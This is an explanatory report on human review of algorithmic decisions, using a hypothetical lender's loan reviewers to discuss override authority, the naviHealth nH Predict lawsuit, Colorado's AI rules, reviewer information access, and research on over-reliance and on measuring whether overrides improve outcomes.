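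Another of their results is that a subordinate works harder to inform himself when he expects his choice to stand, so a superior who gives up formal authority gets more initiative but has less control. A team leader who regularly reverses her reviewers' overrides should expect them to read files less closely. This is one reason to let a reviewer's decision stand when it falls within the reviewer's limit.

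Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) extend this approach to AI in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. An employer can give the decision to a person or to an AI system. The system's choices may be closer to what the employer wants, but a person who expects the system to decide has little reason to study the case. An employer that needs this effort is more likely to give the person authority. It may even prefer an AI system that is biased or less reliable, because people work harder when their judgement matters more.

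The theory does not show how large the effect is, and a lender could not defend a deliberately worse credit model to the applicants it harmed. The lender should instead check reviewers' work again after each upgrade, even if the model's accuracy has risen, because a better model can make reviewers less careful.

### The naviHealth target

In Aghion and Tirole's model, people fail to use their authority because they lack knowledge. Others may have the knowledge but find that acting on it counts against them. A lawsuit over naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, concerns a reported case of this.

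naviHealth manages care after hospital for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health insurance programme for older people. Its tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. The health news outlet STAT reported that, according to internal documents, managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts.

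A target like that would leave little room for judgement. Suppose a staff member has 50 patients with projected stays of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in total. If the target applied to her total, she could go over by 10 days. One patient who needed two extra weeks would put her over the limit unless she shortened someone else's stay.

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. Coordinators who can't establish that a stay is medically necessary refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. Only these directors, who are physicians with 8 to 12 weeks of training in the job, can deny coverage. The company told the court that the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying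 on nH Predict. An Optum spokesperson had earlier called the tool "a guide" for providers and families and said the lawsuit had no merit, according to the trade publication Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

On paper, this division of authority protects patients, because the most numerous staff can only decide in the patient's favour. But coordinators also use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, though the company says the schedule ultimately depends on their clinical judgement. At each review, a coordinator either authorises more days or refers the case to a physician. A coordinator under pressure to match the projection would have a reason to refer a case she could have approved. The company's account and STAT's could therefore both be true, because physicians may make every denial while a target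 affects which cases reach them and when.

The coordinators' performance measures would help settle this. UnitedHealth agreed to hand over the criteria it used to evaluate medical directors, along with documents to show that their pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. It objected to handing over the coordinators' measures, arguing that they were irrelevant because coordinators do not deny care. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge largely sided with the patients and their families, granting six of their seven categories of requests at least in part, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

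In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. The two remaining contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In August 2026 the plaintiffs were opposing a late attempt to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator, according to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). Their motion to represent a wider class of patients is due by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). No court has yet decided what part the tool played in the denials.

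### Reporting lines and blame

The lender could create the same problem even without a target for agreement with the model. Reviewers may feel pressure to approve if they report to a sales manager, or to refuse if they report to a manager whose bonus depends on low defaults. Moving them to the risk or compliance department reduces the first pressure but may increase the second, and takes them further from colleagues who know the customers. A reasonable compromise is to keep ordinary reviewers in lending operations, have someone outside that department set their pay and performance ratings, and place appeals reviewers in a separate department. This would also fit Colorado's rules on independence, steering and retaliation.

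Fear of blame held back the Polish counsellors, and lenders' record-keeping can make that fear worse. If a reviewer approves 20 previously refused loans a month and 5% of them default, the records will show 12 bad loans a year under her name, but no report will list the good applicants whom a more cautious colleague turned away.

A reviewer can also take the blame when an automated system fails. Madeleine Elish, whom the EDPS cites, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A reviewer who has 78 seconds per case and formal responsibility for the result could easily become one. The EDPS checklist recommends a root-cause analysis after each failure, which traces step by step what went wrong and why, instead of a search for a scapegoat.

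The lender's fairest rule is to judge an override by the evidence the reviewer had when she made it. If she recorded the bank statements and her calculation, a later default should not count against her, though the outcomes of overridden loans as a group are a proper test of the policy. The rule should not protect reviewers who invent evidence or favour friends. It should also cover decisions to agree with the model, so that a reviewer who approves its recommendation without opening the file can't use the model as an excuse.

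It is hard to verify that an organisation honours its written protection for reviewers who override unless it keeps the right records. UnitedHealth told the court that naviHealth's personnel records sit in at least three databases, that someone would have to examine each file to find disciplinary action over performance, and that the files don't include managers' notes. The company was arguing that the search would be too burdensome, so it had reason to stress the difficulty. But such an employer would also struggle to show that it had never punished anyone for departing from a tool's prediction. The lender has only 20 reviewers, so once a year it could compare the ratings, pay and departures of those who override often with those of the rest.

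## What must reviewers be able to see, and who controls access to it?

A reviewer who can override the model without risking her job still has to know when to do it. For that she needs evidence about the case, such as bank statements, pay records and the applicant's own account. She also needs to know the tool's intended use, its limits, the data it uses, its known errors, which version produced the recommendation, and the main factors behind it.

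With only the bank statements, a reviewer could work out an applicant's income but might not realise that the model had counted only three months of it. If she knew only that the model misreads seasonal income, she couldn't tell whether this applicant's income was seasonal.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's rules includes a second version of its lease example, in which the property company's reviewer needs to know about both the tenant and the tool. The tenant has always paid in full and on time, and the tool's data is correct, but the tool still predicts that the tenant is unlikely to pay. The reviewer understands how the tool should work, suspects a malfunction and decides that the company needs to audit it. If the company can't correct the tool, it has to review the tenant's evidence afresh. A reviewer who knew nothing about the tool could see that the prediction looked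 odd, but couldn't tell whether the tool had failed or had found a real risk.

### From the developer to the case screen

The lender collects most of the case evidence itself, but information about the tool comes from the developer and passes through several departments. Suppose the developer knows that its model underestimates seasonal income because it uses only the last three months of deposits. The table shows how that fact would reach the reviewer.

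| Stage | What the reviewer needs it to contain | How the fact gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's documentation | The three-month limit and its effect on seasonal workers | A vague line about "reduced accuracy for irregular earners" |
| Contract | A right to known errors, the factors behind each result and notice of changes | Procurement secures only a user manual |
| Registry (the lender's internal list of its AI systems) | The version in use, its known errors and a named owner | A link to a 90-page file that nobody has read |
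| Reviewer guidance | An instruction to get 12 months of statements if income is seasonal | General advice to take care with unusual incomes |
| Case screen | The income figure the model used and the months it came from | A score and the word "refuse" |

Colorado's rules help most with the early stages. The August draft partly fills the statute's gap on the factors behind an individual result by adding that developers should, "as appropriate", include instructions for working out the primary factors behind a specific output. "Should" is weaker than the "must" in neighbouring provisions, so the lender would still want a right to these instructions in its contract.

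The draft also covers products that contain another company's tool. If the credit model uses a third company's software to read bank deposits, the seasonal error may come from that software. A developer that builds such a tool into its product would have to make reasonable efforts to get the original documentation and then pass it on.

Even complete documentation may be of little use. In its rulemaking notice, the Colorado Department of Law asked which information deployers were most likely to read. It also asked whether developers should have to disclose their test results, or disclose that they had run no tests. Without such disclosure, an empty list of known errors could mean that the developer found none or that it did not test for them.

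DLA Piper recommends that developers supply logs, explanation tools and information about known failure modes and changes, but warns deployers not to treat this documentation as complete. The lender's own reviewers will find errors that the developer missed. When their reason codes point to such an error, the registry's owner should add it to the guidance straight away, without waiting for the developer to confirm it.

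### When the model changes

Guidance goes out of date when the developer changes the model. Colorado's statute requires developers to notify deployers of material updates "within a reasonable time". They can use public release notes if they also tell each deployer directly that the notes are out. The statute doesn't expressly require notice before the change. If notice reached the lender two weeks after the change, the new version would have processed about 23,000 applications, and reviewers would have checked about 1,900 of them using the old guidance.

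The lender could therefore negotiate 30 days' notice of model updates and the right to stay on the old version until it is ready to switch. The notice would go to the registry's owner, who would compare the two versions' known errors, rewrite the guidance and order new practice files. The lender would switch only after the owner confirmed that this work was done. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and won't delay an update, the lender could send more cases to reviewers until the new guidance is ready.

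Reviewers may still need the old guidance after the lender switches to a new version of the AI system. An applicant whom the lender refused in March may appeal in April, after the switch, and the appeals reviewer then needs to know the faults of the March version. Each case record should therefore include the version number, and the lender should keep the guidance for every version whose decisions people can still appeal.

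### Access by role

The people who check a decision don't all need the same information. The lender could divide access like this.

| Role | Information about applicants | Information about the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The files assigned to her, with unnecessary details masked | Intended use, limits, version, known errors and the main factors in the case |
| Team leader | All the team's files, including overrides and reasons | The same, plus patterns of error across files |
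| Internal auditor | Any file, without the power to change it, and the log of who opened it | Full documentation, contracts and test results |
| Developer | Examples of suspected errors, without names | Everything about its own model |

A reviewer who could open any file could look up a neighbour or help a friend, so the software should show her only the cases assigned to her and log each file she opens. When two people review the same case independently, neither should see the other's answer before recording her own.

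Auditors sometimes need data that reviewers should not have. For example, auditors need to know each applicant's sex to test whether reviewers treat men and women differently, but a reviewer can work out an applicant's income without it. Auditors can run this test on a separate data set that has no names.

The developer needs examples of errors to correct the system, but removing names from those examples may not protect the applicants. An employer, a small town and a date of application could be enough to identify someone. The contract should limit how long the developer may keep the examples and state whether it may use them to train other models.

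The IT department would normally set access permissions in the software, but it shouldn't decide what they are. Lending operations shouldn't decide alone either, because a manager who wants faster reviews could remove documents from the reviewers' screen. The risk department and the privacy team could approve each role's access together, and check it again when people change jobs or the model changes.

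### The argument over trade secrets

Developers have reasons to keep some of this information from their customers. A competitor with the source code and the weights (the numbers a model learns from its training data) could copy the model. Applicants who knew exactly how the model scored them could adjust their applications to gain higher scores than they merit. Crenshaw similarly warned that if consumers were given their scores under Colorado's interim rules, people could use them to reverse-engineer a model's logic.

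This argument applies less strongly to reviewers, who often see the scores anyway and can sign confidentiality agreements. It still has some force, because a reviewer who knew every threshold could coach a friend through an application.

A reviewer can do most of her job without the code or the weights. To challenge a decision to refuse a seasonal worker, she needs to know what income figure the model used, which deposits it came from and how much it affected the result. The weights would be a long list of numbers she couldn't interpret. Colorado's statute sets roughly the same limit, at the principal factors. Under the August draft, a developer that withholds required information must cite its legal authority. If the reason is a trade secret, the developer must still provide enough information in another form to meet the statute's requirements.

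But the principal factors may not be enough if the developer won't disclose what one of them measures. If the screen shows only "financial stability index: low", for example, the reviewer can't check the index against the bank statements. The explanation may also be wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that methods for explaining a model's results after the fact often give conflicting signals about the same result. A reviewer who sees only one explanation can't tell whether another method would have given a different one.

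The lender can deal with many of these cases without giving reviewers the code, for example by letting a reviewer correct an input and run the model again. If the recommendation changes from "refuse" to "approve" when she corrects the income, she knows that income was decisive. Someone with unlimited runs could gradually work out how the model behaves, so the developer might want to cap the number of runs. For suspected faults in the model itself, an independent expert could examine the code under a confidentiality agreement and report the findings to the lender.

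If the developer refuses all of this, the lender's reviewers can decide a case from scratch but can't explain what the model got wrong. The lender would do better to buy a different model for decisions that people can appeal.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Giving reviewers as much explanation as the developer will provide may make them too ready to accept the AI system's advice. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong, and newer experiments have found the same problem in some tasks but not in others.

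Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. The simplest screen showed only the model's overall verdict. Other screens added a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications, or both.

| | Plainest screen | Fullest screen |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
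| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People whose screen showed the most information made more correct decisions because they followed the AI's advice more often and most of it was right. They were no better than the other group at telling good advice from bad, and both groups did worse than the AI would have alone.

Showing people the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications reduced the share of wrong advice they rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%. The explanations had no statistically significant effect on this share. People relied more on the advice when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change people's decisions.

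Suppose the model is wrong on 800 of the 4,000 referred cases, and the lender's reviewers behave like the people in this experiment. With the fullest screen, they would make about 307 fewer false overrides a month but miss 67 more of the model's errors. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would see an improvement, but the change could do more harm than good if missing an error is much worse than rejecting good advice.

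Explanations worked much better in one of three small studies reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty people answered questions from the US law school admission test with AI advice that was right 60% of the time. Those who also saw a language model's explanation corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. Overall accuracy was 72.5% with the explanation and 48.5% without it. Explanations written by human experts helped less.

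The result was different for visual puzzles in which people had to find the missing part of a pattern. People given a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group. But with 20 people in each group, the differences could have been due to chance.

The contrast may be because people could check the explanation of a law school question against the text in front of them, which is harder with a visual pattern. Mishra and colleagues cite research finding that whether people can verify a claim themselves predicts reliance better than whether they get an explanation. For the lender, this favours showing reviewers "income of $1,000 a month, from deposits in January to March", which they can check against the bank statements in a minute, over a fluent paragraph about the applicant's finances.

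Breaking a long analysis into pieces may not help reviewers. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested a language model's commentary on AI predictions of people's income and of whether offenders would reoffend. Some participants saw all the commentary at once, and others saw it piece by piece in random order. Neither format seemed to get people to reflect critically on the AI's recommendation. The random order may have kept people from focusing on the most important points.

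### Confidence scores

The EDPS checklist recommends showing a confidence score with each output. If the score tracks the model's accuracy, a reviewer can see from it which recommendations need the most scrutiny. Even then, people may not use the score well.

Cohen and colleagues showed some participants the probability that the AI assigned to each possible answer. On the visual puzzles, this group corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, the highest rate of any group, though the differences between groups could have been due to chance. On the law school questions, the probabilities made almost no difference to overall accuracy, which was 47% with them and 48.5% without.

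After the experiment, the researchers also calculated how accurate decisions on the visual puzzles would have been if the AI's answer had stood whenever its top choice was well ahead of the next, with the person's answer used otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities and decided every case. This rule was not tested with new people, but the result suggests that the lender may get more from confidence scores by using them to choose which cases to refer than by showing them to reviewers.

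### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. This is an example of "cognitive forcing", which means designing a screen so that people have to think for themselves. Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing in 2021. According to Mishra and colleagues, it reduces over-reliance but takes more effort.

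Answering before seeing the AI's answer can also make people hold on to their own mistakes. In another study, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles by giving their own answer, then seeing the AI's answer, and finally seeing an explanation. Participants could change their answer after each step.

| | Own answer | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
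| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but its explanation only made them more confident. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet their own final accuracy was far lower. The more confident they were at the start, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's answer. Everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the study can't show how much of this reluctance came from having already committed to an answer.

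Giving an answer first does little to stop people from following a model if they are unsure of that answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models changed people's answers 89% of the time when their initial confidence was low and 44% of the time when it was high. These figures come from separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the gap. Even a consistently unhelpful model persuaded unsure participants 61% of the time. A reviewer who doesn't know how to assess seasonal income will probably follow the model even if she records her own view first, so recording a view first works best alongside training in credit.

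The lender could ask reviewers for a provisional decision before the screen shows the recommendation. If that adds a minute to each review, the 4,400 monthly reviews will take about 73 more hours, or 4% of the pool's review time. A record of the provisional decisions would also give the lender evidence of independent judgement. On an appeal, the reviewer already knows that the lender refused the loan, but the screen could still hide the score and the model's reasons until she has worked out the applicant's income.

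### One refused loan

Suppose a hotel worker applies in April for a $12,000 loan over three years. The model recommends refusal, and the lender refers the case to a reviewer before sending a decision. The worker earns $5,200 a month from April to October and $1,000 a month for the rest of the year. The model estimated the worker's income at $1,000 a month, based on the deposits for January to March.

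The three months of statements on file seem to confirm this, so the reviewer needs to see more than the statements and the recommendation. The screen could present the case to her in four steps.

| Step | What the screen shows | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The application, the statements, the applicant's note about seasonal work, and the known errors of the version that scored the case | Asks for nine more months of statements and a letter from the hotel |
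| 2 | The new documents | Works out the income and records a provisional decision |
| 3 | The recommendation, the income figure the model used, the months it came from and the other main factors | Compares the model's figure with her own |
| 4 | Her approval limit and the reason codes | Approves the loan, selects "income misread" and attaches her calculation |

The applicant earned $41,400 over 12 months, or $3,450 a month. Rent and existing debts come to $1,250 a month, and the new loan would add $399 at 12% interest. Together these take 48% of the applicant's average income, which is within the lender's limit of 50%. They would take 165% of the model's income figure. The reviewer also checks that the applicant's summer savings lasted through the previous winter, because an average can hide months in which someone can't pay.

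The reviewer needed to see the applicant's note and the model's known errors, which gave her a reason to ask for more statements. She also needed the power to request documents and a way to pause the case until they arrived.

Besides income, the statements might show payments to a clinic, donations to a church and union dues. The EDPS recommends masking sensitive data that a reviewer doesn't strictly need. The lender's software could replace those payees' names with broad categories but leave the dates and amounts. It could also hide the applicant's photograph, name, date of birth and marital status.

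Masking can remove evidence that the reviewer needs. She has to see the hotel's name to match the deposits to the hotel's letter. Child support payments reveal something about the applicant's family, but they are also a regular expense, so the amount has to stay visible. If the reviewer suspects that the model has mixed up two people with the same name, she needs the name and date of birth. The software could reveal them when she enters a reason, and log the request.

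The EDPS also recommends testing the screen with the people who will use it. The lender could give reviewers old files with known errors, mask half of the files, and check whether reviewers catch fewer errors in those.

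## Do overrides improve decisions, and how can an organisation tell?

The lender's screens, training and delegation matrix exist so that reviewers can correct the model when it is wrong. The override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest check on whether they do, because the software counts every override. However, the rate does not distinguish good overrides from bad ones.

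### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose a tool that recommends approving or refusing applications is wrong in 5% of cases. Team A catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs. Team B catches 20% of the errors and wrongly overrides 4.1% of the correct outputs.

| Per 1,000 cases | No review | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 0 | 30 | 10 |
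| Errors missed | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| False overrides | 0 | 19 | 39 |
| Total overrides | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| Final errors | 50 (5%) | 39 (3.9%) | 79 (7.9%) |

Both teams override 4.9% of cases, but Team A reduces the error rate from 5% to 3.9%, while Team B raises it to 7.9%, which is worse than having no review. A manager who saw only the override rate would think the teams equally good.

Because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, even a small rate of false overrides adds many errors. When there are only two possible decisions, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Team A was right in 30 of its 49 overrides and Team B in 10.

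The same team can reduce errors with one model and increase them with another. If the developer cut the tool's error rate to 2%, Team A would catch 12 errors per 1,000 cases and make about 20 false overrides. That would leave 28 errors, compared with 20 without review. But if the organisation sent reviewers only doubtful cases, with a 20% error rate, even Team B would help slightly, reducing the rate to 19.3%. This is another reason for the lender to check its reviewers again after each upgrade, using the kinds of cases they actually get.

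These sums weight all errors equally, but some may do more harm than others. If missing an error did four times as much harm as a false override, Team B's 10 catches would just outweigh its 39 false overrides. An organisation should decide on the weighting before it looks at the results, or it will be tempted to pick one that makes its reviewers look useful.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is with seeded cases, which are test cases with known right answers placed among real ones. The lender could take a closed file in which the model misread the applicant's income, change the identifying details and put it in the queue with the wrong recommendation attached. Reviewers would know that such cases exist but not which ones they are. The software would have to prevent a reviewer's decision on a seeded case from causing a letter to be sent or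 a loan to be issued.

Reviewing 60 seeded errors a quarter would take the lender's reviewers about 25 hours. If they caught 36, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish Team A from Team B, but not to show whether a new training course has raised detection from 50% to 60%. Halving the margin would take 240 cases. With 20 reviewers, 60 cases is only three each, so the lender could assess the group's detection rate but not any individual's.

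False overrides are harder to measure because they are rarer. To reliably tell a 2% rate from a 4.1% rate, the lender would need about 1,000 correct outputs for each team. The test would also cover only the kinds of error the lender had thought to plant. Reviewers who are good at catching misread income may still miss a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

A blind second review can find those faults. Another reviewer decides the same case without seeing the model's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, and a senior colleague settles any disagreement. The lender already repeats the review of 10% of the 4,000 cases referred each month. But if reviewers override 4.9% of cases, or 196, a random 10% sample will include only about 20 overrides. For the same effort, the lender could send all 196 overrides for second review, mixed with 204 randomly chosen agreements so that the second reviewers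 can't tell which cases were overrides.

Suppose the second review upholds 120 of the 196 overrides (61%) and finds that reviewers should have overridden the model in 4 of the 204 agreements. Scaled up to all agreements, that suggests about 75 missed errors a month, but because the review found only four, the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 190. The lender would have a good estimate of how often its overrides are right but only a rough one of how many errors its reviewers miss. Seeded cases are a better way to estimate missed errors. As with kappa, agreement between two reviewers can mean that they share a mistake.

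Breaking the results down by reason code can reveal differences that the combined figure hides. If second reviewers upheld 63% of overrides overall, but 45 of 50 coded "income misread" and only 12 of 40 coded "same facts, different judgement", the lender would have a case for keeping reviewers' authority to correct income and narrowing their authority to substitute their own judgement.

Later outcomes are incomplete evidence, because the lender has none for the refusals that reviewers uphold. Comparing loans granted by override with the whole loan book is also unfair to reviewers, because the model refused those applicants for being riskier than average. A better comparison is with loans that the model only just approved.

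Time per case is the weakest of these measures. It can show that a reviewer didn't read a loan file, if they spent only 1.2 seconds on it, but a reviewer can spend 25 minutes on a file and still get the decision wrong.

### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

A technical fault created something like a seeded test at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 and flags those with a high predicted risk that a child will be removed from home. Screeners need a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged report. Because of the fault, some of the data reached the tool as zeros, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score.

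De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017. Screeners sent 66% of flagged reports for investigation, but only 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent on almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the families then opened a case for more than half of the group whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

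The screeners had paid some attention to the tool. They sent on about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but afterwards they sent on more of the high-scoring ones and fewer of the low-scoring ones.

This is encouraging, but a score counted as "wrong" only if it differed from the model's own correct calculation, so the study does not measure how well screeners spot children whom a working model would misjudge. Also, more than half of the mistaken flags still led to an investigation, although the call itself may have justified some of those investigations.

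De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the work helped. Screeners heard the call, which the tool did not use. They also had access to the family's records and time to check them, and the data there was correct. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers couldn't test any of these explanations, and they ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

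### Hiring managers and bail judges

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015; revised 2017, published 2018) found that more overrides went with worse results in hiring. The study followed 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and firms encouraged recruitment managers to use the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. Introducing the test lengthened the time new workers stayed in the job by about 25%. This mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, much of it spent in paid training.

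The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6% to 7% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants.

The firms that recorded output per hour showed no evidence that managers' exceptions brought in more productive workers, which might have made up for their leaving sooner. Green applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. The main gap in the data is that it records hires but not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down could look as if she had overruled the test. The result held in groups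 with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the closest thing to a field test of Team A and Team B. It covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States from 2016 to 2020. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence, so the researchers knew what counted as a good decision.

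They faced the lender's problem with outcomes, since a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. They got around it because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show roughly how all defendants below that score would behave if released. Where no judge was lenient enough, the researchers extrapolated from the trend across judges. They repeated this for many scores to estimate how much misconduct would follow if the algorithm alone decided whom to release. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that no judge looked worse just for being lenient.

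On this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the rest, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their override rates would not have identified them as the better judges.

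The 2025 journal version by Angelova and colleagues has the same main results. Their method would suit a lender whose software assigns cases at random. The lender could use it to test its policy on overrides, but shouldn't use it to set individual bonuses, because even the judges' average of about 610 cases each was generally too few to tell reliably which judges were good.

Another study of bail decisions suggests that people sometimes follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. In Kentucky, judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* reports that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that this happened even when the predictions had not changed, so the judges were not responding to new information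 about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the person making it. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the release goes wrong. At the lender, a high agreement rate could likewise reflect reviewers' wish to avoid blame as much as their trust in the model.

### Two experiments with shop merchants

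Retailers have an advantage in judging overrides because they can run an experiment and measure the effect on profits. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report an experiment at a car-parts seller whose merchants could override its planning software. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but they raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and reduced them on mature and declining ones. Growing products have a shorter sales history, so merchants presumably had information about them that the software lacked.

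A later experiment, also at a chain selling car parts, had the opposite result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that merchants raised profitability by an average of 4.92% when they could adjust the sales forecast fed into an inventory algorithm. The trial covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, according to their web appendix. Only 521 of the products were in their growth stage, so the gain is unlikely to have come from those alone.

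The obvious difference is that merchants in the later experiment corrected the algorithm's inputs and let it calculate the rest, while those in the earlier one overrode its decisions. That fits the advice to let credit reviewers correct an income figure and run the model again. But the experiments may have differed in other ways, and neither compared the two kinds of intervention directly. The 2025 experiment also found that better forecasts do not necessarily lead to better profits. Similarly, it would be a mistake for a lender to assume that more accurate income figures had led to better loans without checking.

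### People and AI together

Laboratory experiments can compare people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together, which field studies rarely can. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to combine results from different tasks. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. In tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a loan reviewer does, that shortfall was 0.27.

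The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI did, adding a person made results worse than leaving the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

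AI systems have improved a great deal since those experiments, but the pattern persists. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) released *AutoAnalysis*, a new version of their review that AI agents update as studies appear. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

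The new analysis differs from the 2024 review in some details. Experiments in which people and AI handled separate parts of a task had better results, and explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which was not the case in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as ideas to test in future experiments, because studies that divide up the work may also differ in other ways. Only 171 of the 1,955 results compared people and AI together with AI alone. The analysis also leaves out simple predictive models, so the 2024 review is the better guide for tools such as credit scores.

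The comparison with AI alone matters to the lender only where it can choose whether to use a reviewer. If the law entitles an applicant to human review, the lender can't drop the reviewer because the model does better without her. It can still use the finding to decide which other cases to refer, favouring the types of case on which its reviewers, working alone, do better than the model.

### When overriders did well

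The people whose overrides helped generally had relevant information that the tool lacked. Screeners had heard the call, and merchants knew their newer products. But extra information is not enough, because both the strong and the weak bail judges had it. In a survey, the strong judges said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weak ones put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. Weak judges also overreacted to events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

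For the lender, this means telling reviewers which extra facts are worth looking for. A signed job offer or a year of bank statements helps show whether an applicant can repay, but the applicant's manner on the telephone probably doesn't, and neither does another borrower's default last week.

Feedback may explain why some people learn to tell the difference, but the evidence for this is weaker. The recruitment managers in the hiring study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to see their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving managers more information about how their hires turn out. The strong and weak bail judges had similar years of experience, so time in the job had not been enough by itself. None of these studies tested feedback directly. The lender could easily try it by showing each reviewer the results of her seeded cases and second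 reviews every month.

Overrides are also more useful when reviewers can save them for cases where they have something to add. The merchants in the 2020 experiment would have made the company more money if they had not overridden recommendations for its mature products. If a lender expected every reviewer to override 5% of cases, a reviewer with a run of correct recommendations would have to override some of them to meet the target.

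### Green's critique

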